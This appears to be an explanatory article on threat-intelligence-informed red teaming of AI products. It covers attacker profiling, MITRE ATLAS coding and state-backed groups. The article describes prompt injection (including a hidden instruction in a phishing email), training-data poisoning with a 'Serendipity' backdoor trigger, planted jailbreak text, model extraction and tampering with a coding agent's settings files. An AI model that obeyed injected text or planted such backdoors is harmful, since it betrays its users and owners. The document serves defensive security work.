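# Threat-intelligence-informed red teaming of AI systems

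## Red teams, threat intelligence and three kinds of attack on AI

Threat-intelligence-informed red teaming is a way to test the security of AI systems. A team attacks a system with its owner's permission, basing its attacks on evidence about who real attackers are, what they want and how they have operated before. The method comes from network security, and security teams now apply it to chatbots, coding assistants, mail filters and other products that contain an AI model.

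### What a red team does

In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group of people authorised to imitate a possible adversary's attack on an organisation. The group aims to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The defenders are called the blue team. According to NIST, a *red team exercise* should reflect real-world conditions and assess the organisation as well as its computers.

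*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security, to probe classified systems.

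Several other kinds of test have similar names. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) distinguishes them by how far the tester goes and whom the tester imitates. A vulnerability scan is mostly automatic and looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them. Penetration testers exploit the weaknesses to find out how far an intruder could get and which data or business processes would suffer. A red team also exploits weaknesses, but it copies the behaviour of a specific adversary, or a category of adversaries, to learn how well the organisation would withstand an attack by them. These categories overlap. Penetration testers also try to duplicate what adversaries do under the US federal control on penetration testing, which is described on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page.

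An imaginary online shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. A scan might show that the assistant's server runs outdated software. A penetration tester would use that flaw to break in and see whether they could reach the customer database. A red team would start from a particular attacker, such as a fraud gang that wants refunds on orders it never placed and wants to avoid detection. The team would use the gang's methods, perhaps a doctored email or a phone call to the shop's staff, and record whether anyone at the shop noticed.

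AI adds to the confusion because many developers use "red teaming" to mean testing a model for harmful output, by typing prompts until it insults someone or gives dangerous advice. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, an account of Google's AI red team, call that "adversarial testing" and leave it mainly to the engineers who build the product. They keep "red teaming" for the end-to-end simulation of an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario. The usage is far from settled. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming still looks for flaws in single models and neglects the larger systems around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly contrasts AI red teaming with the work of cyber red teams, which is based on realistic threat modelling and adversary emulation (copying the documented behaviour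 of a particular attacker).

### Threat intelligence and TTPs

A red team needs information about attackers to imitate them. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a NIST publication, defines threat information broadly as anything that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker. It becomes threat intelligence once someone has combined, analysed and interpreted it to support a decision. The rawest kind of threat information is the indicator, a technical trace such as a suspicious internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Descriptions of an attacker's behaviour are called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is a high-level description of what the attacker is doing at a given stage, a technique is the method, and a procedure is a detailed account of how the attacker carried out that method.

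Scattered Spider, a criminal group that extorts money from large companies, is a good example. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the group in *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory it issues with the FBI and Canadian, Australian and British agencies. One tactic in the advisory is initial access, the stage at which an attacker first gets into a network. The technique is voice phishing, or deceiving somebody over the phone. The procedure, as of the July 2025 update, takes several calls. Members of the group collect personal details about an employee from social media and leaked databases. They call to learn which steps the company's IT help desk requires for a password reset, then call again to gather the information they will need. Finally, they pose as the employee and persuade the help desk to reset the password and move the second login factor to a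 device they control.

The advisory also contains indicators, including web domains that combine the target's name with the word "helpdesk". A blue team can block these domains. Red teams draw more on TTPs because they can do little with a domain, but they can phone their own company's help desk and work through the attackers' whole procedure. TTPs also go out of date, though more slowly than indicators. In the original 2023 text, the callers posed as the help desk and phoned employees; the update added callers who posed as employees and phoned the help desk. CISA warns that the group often changes its methods to stay undetected.

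### The parts of an AI product

A help desk is an obvious target, whereas an AI product offers an attacker several less familiar ones. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, count as components the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying it, and the software around it, including any private data and tools within its reach. In the case of the shop's assistant these come to seven parts:

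- The model is a large file of numbers, its weights or parameters, which a computer uses to turn input text into output text.
- The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the shop's developers put ahead of every conversation, for example on which refunds the assistant may grant.
- The training data is the text from which the model learned. It includes any examples for fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training for a particular job.
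- Retrieved documents are texts that the software fetches while the model is at work: the returns policy, a product page, the customer's email.
- Tools are functions that the model can call, such as the order database or the refund system. A model that acts through tools is an agent.
- The interface is the point where requests come in: a chat window, a mailbox, or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests).
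- Supplier software covers everything that other companies wrote, from code libraries to ready-made model files.

The system prompt, the retrieved documents and the customer's message all reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. Fabian and Crisp illustrate this with a grammar checker for schools. A student adds a request to mark his sentence correct, and the model may comply because it cannot separate the teacher's instructions from the student's input.

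The harm an attack does depends on what the model is connected to. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) write in *How Google Does It* that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company has built the model into a product and let it act or see sensitive information. They add that a model by itself is seldom an attractive target unless the attacker wants to steal the weights. A trick that is harmless in a laboratory can therefore be serious in the shop, where the same model can pay out money. An attacker may also not need to trick the model at all. Fabian and Crisp expected most attacks on AI systems to be of the ordinary kind that threatens any software.

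### Prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the interface, and indirect when it sits in a document, web page or email that the model reads. Fabian and Crisp imagine a webmail service that uses a model to sort messages into phishing and legitimate mail. The phisher has nothing to lose by adding a paragraph that tells the model to classify the message as legitimate, written in white on a white background so that the recipient cannot see it.

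Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it through its interface, which can look like ordinary customer use. In one of Google's examples, a rival company sets up a website offering the same service, forwards each new question to the original model, stores the answers, and eventually trains its own model on the question-and-answer pairs. In weight theft, the attacker steals the model itself by a more familiar route. They deceive an engineer, move through the company's network to a colleague who has access to the model, and copy the file.

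Data poisoning alters the data that a model learns from or retrieves, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Fabian and Crisp describe a model that grades essays. Someone with access to the fine-tuning data inserts the word "Serendipity" into every essay with the best grade, and the model learns to reward any essay that contains it. Hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. Poisoning retrieved documents is similar to indirect prompt injection, but the attacker plants false facts, for example about the returns policy, rather than commands for the assistant.

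A defender can't tell from any of these names what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of damage, and they list prompt injection under every heading that concerns what a generative model does: making the system unavailable, corrupting its results, exposing private information, and bypassing the owner's restrictions on use. A red team that plans to "test prompt injection" has therefore chosen a method but still has to specify an attacker and what that attacker wants to achieve.

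### What an attacker may have

It also has to decide where the attacker stands at the outset. In a presentation on the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev lists control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access. For products that read outside documents, control over those documents matters as well. Four levels cover most cases:

| Access | What the attacker can do | Who might have it at the shop |
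|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send inputs to the model and read its outputs | Any customer |
| Access to content the model reads | Place text where the model will later find it | Anyone who can email the shop or post a product review |
| Access to training data | Add or change examples before training | The owner of a website that the developer copies; a contractor who prepares data |
| Access to weights or staff systems | Copy or alter the model file, or change the prompt, code and data around it | An engineer, or an intruder with an engineer's password |

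With query access alone, an attacker can try direct prompt injection and model extraction. Indirect injection requires the second level of access. Poisoning usually requires the third, which can be easy to get when the developer gathers data from the open web and hard to get when the data sits on a company server. According to Fabian and Crisp, attacks that need internal access could come from a malicious insider or from an outsider skilled enough to break in and work across the network to the AI systems. Attackers can also move from one level to the next, and a single stolen password may take them from the first row of the table to the last.

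Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker's knowledge of a model separately from his access to it. Google's report describes two attacks that use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. In the first, a website matches users' photos to celebrities with a model that anyone can download. The attacker uses his own copy to compute exactly which faint noise will make the model mistake his face for a celebrity's. In the second, a social network keeps its image filter private, so the attacker experiments on a substitute model and relies on the fact that such alterations often work on other models too. Both attackers have the same access, since they can only upload a picture, but the first knows the model well enough to calculate the alteration instead of finding it by trial.

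### Where the method came from

Red teams had long imitated enemies in a general way. In the 2010s, financial regulators tied this imitation to current intelligence through schemes such as the Bank of England's CBEST, in which testers attack a bank using the methods of the groups most likely to target it. For AI, the main shared catalogue of attacker behaviour is ATLAS, from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, and intended it for threat assessment and internal red teaming, among other uses. Its entries come from both observed attacks and demonstrations by red teams and security groups (MITRE, 2023), so an entry does not prove that a criminal or a government has used the technique.

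In July 2023 Google published its own shorter list. Fabian and Crisp chose the methods that they considered "most relevant and realistic for real-world adversaries", on the strength of the company's threat intelligence and its experience of building AI systems. There are six:

- Prompt attacks, which correspond to prompt injection.
- Training data extraction, in which the attacker gets a model to repeat things it memorised. Researchers had recovered the names, addresses and phone numbers of several people in this way.
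- Backdooring the model, by changing its weights or by hiding malicious code in the model file.
- Adversarial examples.
- Data poisoning.
- Exfiltration, which takes in both weight theft and the copying of a model through its answers.

The list is based on the judgement of experienced people, and the evidence for it is uneven. Most of the examples are invented, though research papers support several of them. Theft of a trained model is the only attack that Fabian and Crisp say is already happening. The press report they link to is about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which was quite different from the break-in they describe.

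In March 2026 Google's team was still simulating the same six, although Fabian and Rosenblatt write that it refines the list as capabilities and motives change. They also write that real attacks on AI have fortunately been rare so far, whereas ordinary security can draw on many past breaches. MITRE had stressed in 2023 that such attacks were happening, and cited losses of more than $77 million after an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. The main difficulty in using the method on AI systems is that real cases exist but are too few to fill an exercise, so red teams add attacks that only researchers have carried out. Google's team reviews the research to separate practical attacks from those that are still too theoretical.

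### From reports to revision

Analysts first read threat reports to learn what each attacker did and how good the evidence is. They then write an attacker profile, a structured description of one attacker or type of attacker that covers goal, resources, access, knowledge, TTPs and tolerance of being caught. The red team turns the profile into a scenario with a starting position, a goal and a test of success. The shop's fraud gang might start with only an email address and aim for a refund on an order that never existed; the attack succeeds if the refund goes through before anyone stops it. The team then runs the test, and the shop repairs what failed. The team revises the scenario when new reports come in. A help-desk scenario from 2023, in which the caller rings employees and claims to be from IT, would have needed a second version by July 2025, in which the caller rings IT and claims to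 be an employee.

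## Turning threat reports into a description of an attacker

The writer of a threat report sees only part of an attack. An AI developer sees what people do on its own service, an incident responder sees what an intruder left behind in a victim's network, and a prosecutor sees what investigators could seize. Before analysts copy a fact from a report into an attacker profile, they work out how the writer could have known it. They also check whether the attacker targeted an AI system or only used one, because many reports call both "AI threats".

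### What each source can see

AI developers publish misuse reports about their own customers. They hold the account records, prompts and answers, so they can describe activity that no victim would notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group called APT45 that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Developers can't see what an attacker does with an answer outside the service. For example, Google saw influence campaigners ask its Gemini model for articles and other material, but it never found the results in circulation.

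A developer also cannot see what attackers do with a competitor's model or with models they run on their own computers. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), a Help Net Security article on Google's September report, describes an espionage group with links to China that used a switching program to send its questions to Claude, Gemini or Codex. Misuse reports cover only the accounts that the developer caught, which may make attackers look clumsier than they are. The developer is also judging a product it sells. Google, for example, writes that leading models, including its own, "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", which may well be right.

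Incident responders are specialists a company calls in after a break-in. They see how the intruder entered, what he took and what it cost the victim. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders broke into a company's cloud account and ran up charges for AI models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that some of the bills exceeded $100,000 in a single day and that the worst totals reached $1 million. Responders learn nothing about victims who never noticed a break-in or never called them. They also depend on the victim's records, so they may have nothing to examine after a prompt injection if nobody logged the prompts.

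Security companies sell protection against the attacks they report. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), for example, presents Google's November findings and also promotes one of its products, Google AI Threat Defense. This gives companies an incentive to emphasise whatever is new and alarming, though it is no reason to think the findings are false. Google itself notes in the May report that attackers most often use models for research and troubleshooting, as everybody else does.

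Some of the best evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. In the case behind the November headline, analysts found an unprotected server holding AI agents that compared web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw, wrote an attack and ran it. The server also held stolen data and a configuration file with comments in Russian. Such a find shows an attacker's tools in unusual detail, but only for attackers who leave servers open. Comments in Russian are also weak evidence of who employs the person who wrote them.

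Government advisories can combine reports from many victims with intelligence that no company holds. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source tool for automated penetration testing, since at least August. It listed finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy among the sectors attacked. A red team in one of those sectors could learn from the warning that the threat was relevant to it, but only about three months after the attacks began. Governments often don't disclose how they know something, and blaming a foreign state is also a diplomatic act, so policy may influence an advisory's timing and wording.

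Incident databases gather cases from many reporters. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes one such effort, AI Incident Sharing, through which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense circulates anonymised information about attacks on AI systems and failures in them. Anonymity makes it easier for a company to admit an incident, but harder for an outsider to tell whether two entries describe the same event or whether the attacker had a reason to choose that victim. A rising number of entries may mean more attacks or more companies willing to report them.

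Court records can supply details that the other sources lack, including names, dates, payments, private messages, sworn testimony and sometimes a motive. They are most useful for insiders, whom an employer can identify and a court can reach. They seldom help with state-backed groups, whose members rarely stand trial abroad. Prosecutors include the facts they need to prove the charges and may leave out the technical steps that a red team wants. An indictment is also only an allegation until a court rules. Cases can take years, and the methods may be out of date by then.

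### Attackers who use AI and attackers who target it

A threat report is useful for testing an AI system only if it describes attackers targeting AI rather than just using it. If a group writes better phishing emails with a chatbot, that shows it is good at phishing, but it is almost no evidence of whether the group would, or could, hide an instruction in an email for the online shop's assistant to read.

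Google keeps the two apart in its May report. Under "AI as a Tool" it describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular web-based administration program. Google believes an AI model helped them find the flaw, which let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step. The intended victims were the program's users. A shop that runs the program should repair it, but the attack does nothing to the shop's AI assistant. The same part of the report covers PROMPTSPY, malicious software that targets owners of Android phones. It uses Gemini as a component, sending it a description of the screen and receiving instructions on where to tap or swipe.

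The part headed "AI as a Target" is much shorter. It mainly covers third-party software that AI products depend on. In one case, attackers distributed malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, an agent that users extend by installing packages. The malicious packages contained hidden code that ran on the user's computer. In another, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to several AI models. In early 2026, attackers used familiar methods on the software around leading models, and Google had not seen them achieve a breakthrough against the models' core security.

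Google's findings from February 2026 show that evidence of attackers using AI can differ greatly from evidence of attacks on AI. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* lists Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups that used the model to research victims, prepare phishing or translate. Yet Google (2026) had not observed any direct attacks by groups of this type on leading models or generative AI products. The frequent attempts to copy its models came from private companies. A red team that wanted to imitate those state-backed groups in an attack on a chatbot would therefore have had no evidence of how they attack chatbots.

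The evidence on targets has grown since then. In its September report, Google described a Chinese state group that seeks unpublished AI research at North American institutions. It also described extortionists who stole models, prompts and source code and threatened to publish them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* covers both.

Some cases fall in between, because the attacker uses AI as a tool but has to defeat the developer's safeguards first. For example, an attacker might talk a model out of its safety restrictions to get help with hacking, or open hundreds of accounts under false names. It helps to ask whose defences the attacker had to overcome. In both examples they were the AI developer's, so the developer's red team can rehearse the attacks. A company that only buys access to the model learns much less from them.

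### How ATLAS records an attack

Reports describe the same behaviour in different words, so analysts use a catalogue to make them comparable. MITRE's ATLAS sorts attacker behaviour by tactic and technique, divides many techniques into sub-techniques, and gives each technique and sub-technique an identifier. For example, AML.T0008 is Acquire Infrastructure, a technique under the tactic Resource Development, and AML.T0008.005 is its sub-technique AI Service Proxies. ATLAS case studies break an incident or demonstration into steps and label each step with a technique.

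The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an independent guide, counted 84 and 42 by February 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project phase ending with the April 2026 update contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, many of them on agents and language models. MITRE now releases updates monthly. It has also produced a first Rapid Response Report, a quick analysis of a new incident, and begun writing playbooks for copying attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

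Since September 2025 each technique has also carried a maturity level, which states how good the evidence for its use is. Users of the ATLAS website can now filter by it. MITRE defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it is effective against a realistic AI-enabled system.
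- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

A team that wants to rehearse only what attackers have done can filter for techniques rated Realized and treat the rest as research. However, the rating describes a technique, not a particular attacker. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, lists AI Service Proxies as Realized and cites two posts, one by the AI developer Anthropic and one by the security company Sysdig. These posts may establish that somebody has used such proxies, but not that a given group did, how often it happens, or whether it usually succeeds. Sub-techniques of the same technique can also have different ratings. Another sub-technique of Acquire Infrastructure, the use of short-lived cloud programs to hide where an attack comes from, is rated only Feasible. A technique may also have a low rating only because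 no victim has come forward.

An ATLAS identifier also does not show whether AI was the tool or the target. The project Sundar describes was meant to record both threats to AI systems and malicious uses of AI. Google's May report ends with a table of twelve ATLAS techniques, and only one, the compromise of AI software from a supplier, comes from the part on AI as a target. The others include voice cloning and PROMPTSPY's connection to the attacker's server.

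Analysts also need to note a catalogue's version. On 28 April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic in ATT&CK, the older catalogue for ordinary networks, into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE's *Updates*, April 2026 edition). Google's report of 11 May still uses the old name. The October 2026 edition of *Updates* adds techniques that involve AI to ATT&CK, which increases its overlap with ATLAS. Google had already filed one tool for registering AI accounts under both catalogues, as AML.T0016.002 in ATLAS and T1588.007 in ATT&CK, so anyone who adds up the codes will count that behaviour twice.

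### Grading sources and stating confidence

Many analysts grade a report with the Admiralty system, which NATO forces also use. A letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). Analysts use F when they cannot yet judge the source and 6 when they cannot yet judge the information. The two grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular piece of information is true.

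Likelihood and confidence are separate too. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Confidence describes how well supported a judgement is. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a group is likely to attack next month. The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements.

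Google uses "high confidence", "we assess", "likely" and "allegedly" in the May report without defining them. A careful analyst copies these words into the profile and does not turn them into percentages. In the case of the flaw in the administration program, Google has the attackers' code, so the existence of the attack is an observation. The use of AI is a well-supported inference. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped, though it does not believe the model was Gemini, because the code contains long explanatory comments and an invented severity score and is written in a textbook style. An outside analyst might grade this inference B2 (usually reliable source, probably true information) and raise it to B1 once somebody else had examined the code and agreed.

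Independent confirmation is harder to find than search results make it seem. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine both covered Google's September report, so an analyst who cites all three as independent sources counts Google's judgement three times. A single company's report can also mix several kinds of evidence. The September report drew on Mandiant's cases, the tracking of known groups and the defences of Google's own services, so an analyst has to check which of these each finding came from.

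Attackers' own claims deserve a low grade until someone has tested them. The criminal service Xanthorox advertised an independent AI model, but Google found that it ran on commercial models whose restrictions had been bypassed. Published attack code also needs testing before it can be trusted. After two flaws in the programming language PHP were fixed in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one.

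### A worked example: pooled accounts

In the May report, Google describes two groups that sought large-scale, anonymous access to commercial AI models. Google links both to China and gives them "UNC" names, which it uses for clusters of activity it has not yet assigned to an established group.

UNC6201 tried to use a public Python script that registers premium accounts with an AI service and immediately cancels them. The script allegedly handles the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message confirmation codes. UNC5673 used Claude-Relay-Service, a public tool, to combine several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that users could share them and split the cost. It also used a similar program called CLI-Proxy-API.

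Google's ATLAS table lists four matching techniques but does not name the groups, so the last column matches them to the text of the report.

| ATLAS identifier | Technique | Behaviour in Google's table | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0021 | Establish Accounts | Bulk registration of premium accounts with scripts from GitHub | UNC6201, as an attempt; UNC5673, without details |
| AML.T0016.002 | Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI | Automated abuse of AI providers' registration process | Probably UNC6201, though Google does not name its script |
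| AML.T0016.001 | Obtain Capabilities: Software Tools | Download of CLIProxyAPI and its use to manage access keys | UNC5673 |
| AML.T0008.005 | Acquire Infrastructure: AI Service Proxies | Self-hosted relays such as Claude-Relay-Service | UNC5673 |

The coding has two problems. First, Google is less cautious in the table than in the text. In the table, it writes that actors "leveraged" scripts and bypassed the checks, but in the text it writes that UNC6201 attempted to use a script that allegedly bypasses them. The analyst should keep the weaker wording for that group. Second, the last code fits loosely. MITRE defines the sub-technique *AI Service Proxies* as the use of commercial services that resell access to AI models, while Google applies it to relays that the attackers run themselves. A defender would look for different signs in each case, because a reseller mixes the traffic of many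 customers and a private relay may carry traffic from one group. The profile therefore needs a written description of the procedure next to the code.

All four techniques belong to Resource Development, the stage at which an attacker acquires what he needs for later stages. Google does not state that the two groups work together, so the profile below describes a type of attacker and names the group behind each entry. An entry is "observed" if Google reports having seen the behaviour, "inferred" if Google or the analyst reasoned from something seen, and "assumed" if the red team supplied it because an exercise cannot run without it.

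| Field | Entry | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Two groups with links to China | Inferred | Google's attribution, for which it gives no evidence here |
| Immediate goal | Cheap, anonymous and lasting access to premium models | Inferred | Purpose of the tools; Google names cost as a main barrier for attackers |
| Final goal, UNC5673 | Espionage against governments in South and Southeast Asia | Inferred | Its earlier targets; its overlap with the group TEMP.Hex |
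| Final goal, UNC6201 | | Empty | |
| Resources | Public tools; accounts with three AI providers | Observed | UNC5673 |
| Staff and budget | | Empty | |
| Access | Query access through customer accounts | Observed | UNC5673 |
| Knowledge of sign-up checks | Enough to find and run public tools | Inferred | Both groups |
| Knowledge of the models' inner workings | None | Assumed | The tools do not require any |
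| TTPs | Pooling accounts through self-hosted relays | Observed | UNC5673 |
| TTPs | Automatic registration and cancellation | Observed, as an attempt only | UNC6201 |
| Number of accounts and volume of requests | | Empty | |
| Use of the models once inside | | Empty | |
| Tolerance of being caught | Can afford to lose accounts, but hides who is behind them | Inferred | Disposable accounts; relays |
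| Time to replace a banned account | One day | Assumed | The red team's choice, with no evidence behind it |

The entry for UNC5673's final goal depends on two inferences. The first is that TEMP.Hex is spying, which fits ITPro's report that it used Gemini to compile information on individuals in Pakistan. The second is that UNC5673 shares this goal. But Google writes only that UNC5673 has "notable overlaps" with TEMP.Hex, and overlapping groups may share tools or servers and still have different employers. An analyst would give this entry low confidence.

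Analysts are most tempted to guess at the field for how an attacker uses the models after gaining access. For UNC5673, that field stays empty until somebody publishes evidence about the group. MITRE mentions distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a possible use of service proxies, alongside hacking and phishing, but it is describing attackers in general. Google does not report that UNC5673 was copying Claude, and the code AML.T0008.005 is not enough to support that conclusion.

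Even with these gaps, an AI developer's red team can use the profile. It can open test accounts, route them through a relay, and see whether the company's monitoring recognises them as one customer and how quickly a replacement account gets through after a ban. Google recommends watching for network infrastructure associated with such relays, which gives the team a specific defence to test. The team will also have to assume a number of accounts, and it helps to try several, since a monitor that catches two hundred linked accounts may miss five.

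The profile is nearly useless for the online shop. The shop does not sell access to a model, and nothing in Google's findings suggests that either group would send the shop's assistant a doctored email. The closest threat in the same reports is theft of the shop's access key, which criminals could use to run up charges or resell. This threat would need its own profile, based on Mandiant's cases.

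## Outside attackers: state-backed groups, criminals and hacktivists

The profile of UNC5673 and UNC6201 started from a finding about those two groups, but many red teams must first list the outsiders who might attack their system. Most belong to one of three types. State-backed groups work for a government or under its direction, criminals want money, and hacktivists attack as a political or moral protest and usually want publicity. In 2026 Google described several state-backed and criminal attacks on the software around AI models, but the record on hacktivists consists of one well-documented incident, two protest projects and a good deal of guesswork.

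### Capability and observation

Analysts can judge the threat from states by their capabilities or by what investigators have caught them doing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report on weight theft, starts from capability and sorts attackers into five levels by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | RAND's name for it | People and time | Budget |
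|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred specialists from several fields, one year | Up to $10 million |
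| 5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | A thousand leading specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

At levels 4 and 5, attackers can also ask a government for help, such as legal protection or intercepted communications. RAND matches each level of attacker with a level of security that ought to withstand it. The levels describe operations rather than countries. A government capable of a level 5 operation will still use a small team with ordinary tools if the target's server runs outdated software.

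Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use similar reasoning about integrity attacks, which secretly change how an AI system behaves. They consider states the most likely attackers because states have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They rate insiders and terrorist organisations "moderately likely". They give no percentages for this ranking, and they note that even a state has a limited stock of undisclosed software flaws, may not want to use one on a minor target, and could damage its diplomatic relations if caught.

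The real attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite does not fit the ranking well, because one person carried it out. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a state could do far more damage and hide it better. This is plausible, but they infer it from the resources states have, and the case shows only that one person could manage the attack.

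Based on its observations, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported no direct attacks on frontier models (the most advanced ones) in 2025, but this finding covers only the state-backed and influence groups it tracks. It also excludes attacks on the suppliers of AI products.

A capability estimate is most useful for defences that take years to build, because a developer that waits for the first reported theft of a leading model's weights before protecting its own will start too late. The estimate also allows for attacks that went unnoticed or that victims didn't disclose. However, it doesn't give the red team a procedure to copy, and a year without reported attacks can't refute it, since its supporters can always reply that careful attackers went undetected.

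Observing real attacks shows which method attackers chose when several would have worked, and they often chose a simpler one than one would expect from a capability model. The main weakness of this evidence is that it arrives late. UNC6508, a Chinese-linked group, began stealing research from North American institutions in September 2023, but Google did not describe the campaign publicly until June 2026. Anyone relying on published reports in between would have missed it. The campaign does not contradict Google's statement about 2025, because the group attacked research institutions rather than a frontier model.

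The two approaches also lead to different exercises. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the US intelligence agencies to test the security of AI developers' infrastructure, and private companies to try to poison frontier models. Few companies can put a hundred specialists on a test for a year, but a smaller red team can assume that a level 4 attacker has already obtained an engineer's password and find out how far the attacker could get with it. The exercise then measures the company's internal defences, but not how hard the password was to get.

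### UNC6508 and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE

UNC6508 got in through REDCap, a web application that researchers and nonprofits use to build surveys and databases. According to *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the group exploited flaws in REDCap servers, stole login details with its own malware, and moved into the victims' networks. It then set up a rule that forwarded any email containing one of nearly 150 search terms to a Gmail account. The terms included the phone numbers and addresses of people at the institutions, and phrases about military strategy, advanced technology and medicine.

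AI was one of the group's many interests, and the Reuters story lists it alongside unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare programmes and medical research. Patrick Whitsell, a Google engineer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the group wanted information on medical research, US defence strategy and technology such as autonomous defence systems. Its targets included research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Google links the group to China because the group's methods and choice of information match those of earlier Chinese-linked campaigns. Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning hacking.

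Google's September report added a second activity by UNC6508. The group breaks into cloud accounts and installs openly available AI models there, according to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news article on the report. The victim pays for the computing power, and the group avoids the monitoring that companies such as Google and Anthropic apply to their own services. Neither reported activity involves tricking a chatbot. A university could rehearse these attacks by testing whether its staff notice a new mailbox forwarding rule or an unexpected model running on its cloud account.

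MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group, came closer to an AI product. Help Net Security describes how it attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe in 2026:

1. The attackers created false recruiter profiles. The photos carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks an image as AI-generated.
2. They invited employees to fake meeting websites, which claimed that something was wrong and persuaded the employees to run a "diagnostic" script.
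3. Once inside the network, they reached the company's internal code repositories and altered the settings files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
4. When a developer started Claude Code, it automatically downloaded a program called SOMBERMEME.
5. The attackers created access tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and named them after Microsoft Copilot so that they would look routine.

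SOMBERMEME is a conventional backdoor, a program that lets an intruder back into a computer, rather than hidden behaviour in a model. The attackers didn't have to deceive Claude, because the software around the model applied its settings automatically. Google explains that settings files attract attackers because coding agents can often read local files, run commands and reach outside services, and an agent's settings and instructions affect what it trusts and runs. A reviewer who checks a repository's source code but not its settings files could miss the change.

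The choice of victims suggests that the group was after cryptocurrency, which North Korean groups have stolen for years. Banerjee and Aarne's table of attackers lists geopolitical competition, intelligence and sabotage as a state's motives. A red team working from that table might overlook a state-backed group that wants money.

The profiles below use "observed", "inferred" and "assumed" as before.

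| Field | UNC6508 | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Research and defence information, including work on AI (inferred) | Cryptocurrency (inferred) |
| Resources | Its own malicious software; activity over 26 months (observed). Staff and budget: empty | Fake recruiters and meeting sites; SOMBERMEME (observed). Staff and budget: empty |
| Starting access | REDCap servers that anyone could reach over the internet (observed) | None; employees ran the script for the attackers (observed) |
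| Knowledge | How to run open AI models (inferred) | How Claude Code uses its settings file (inferred) |
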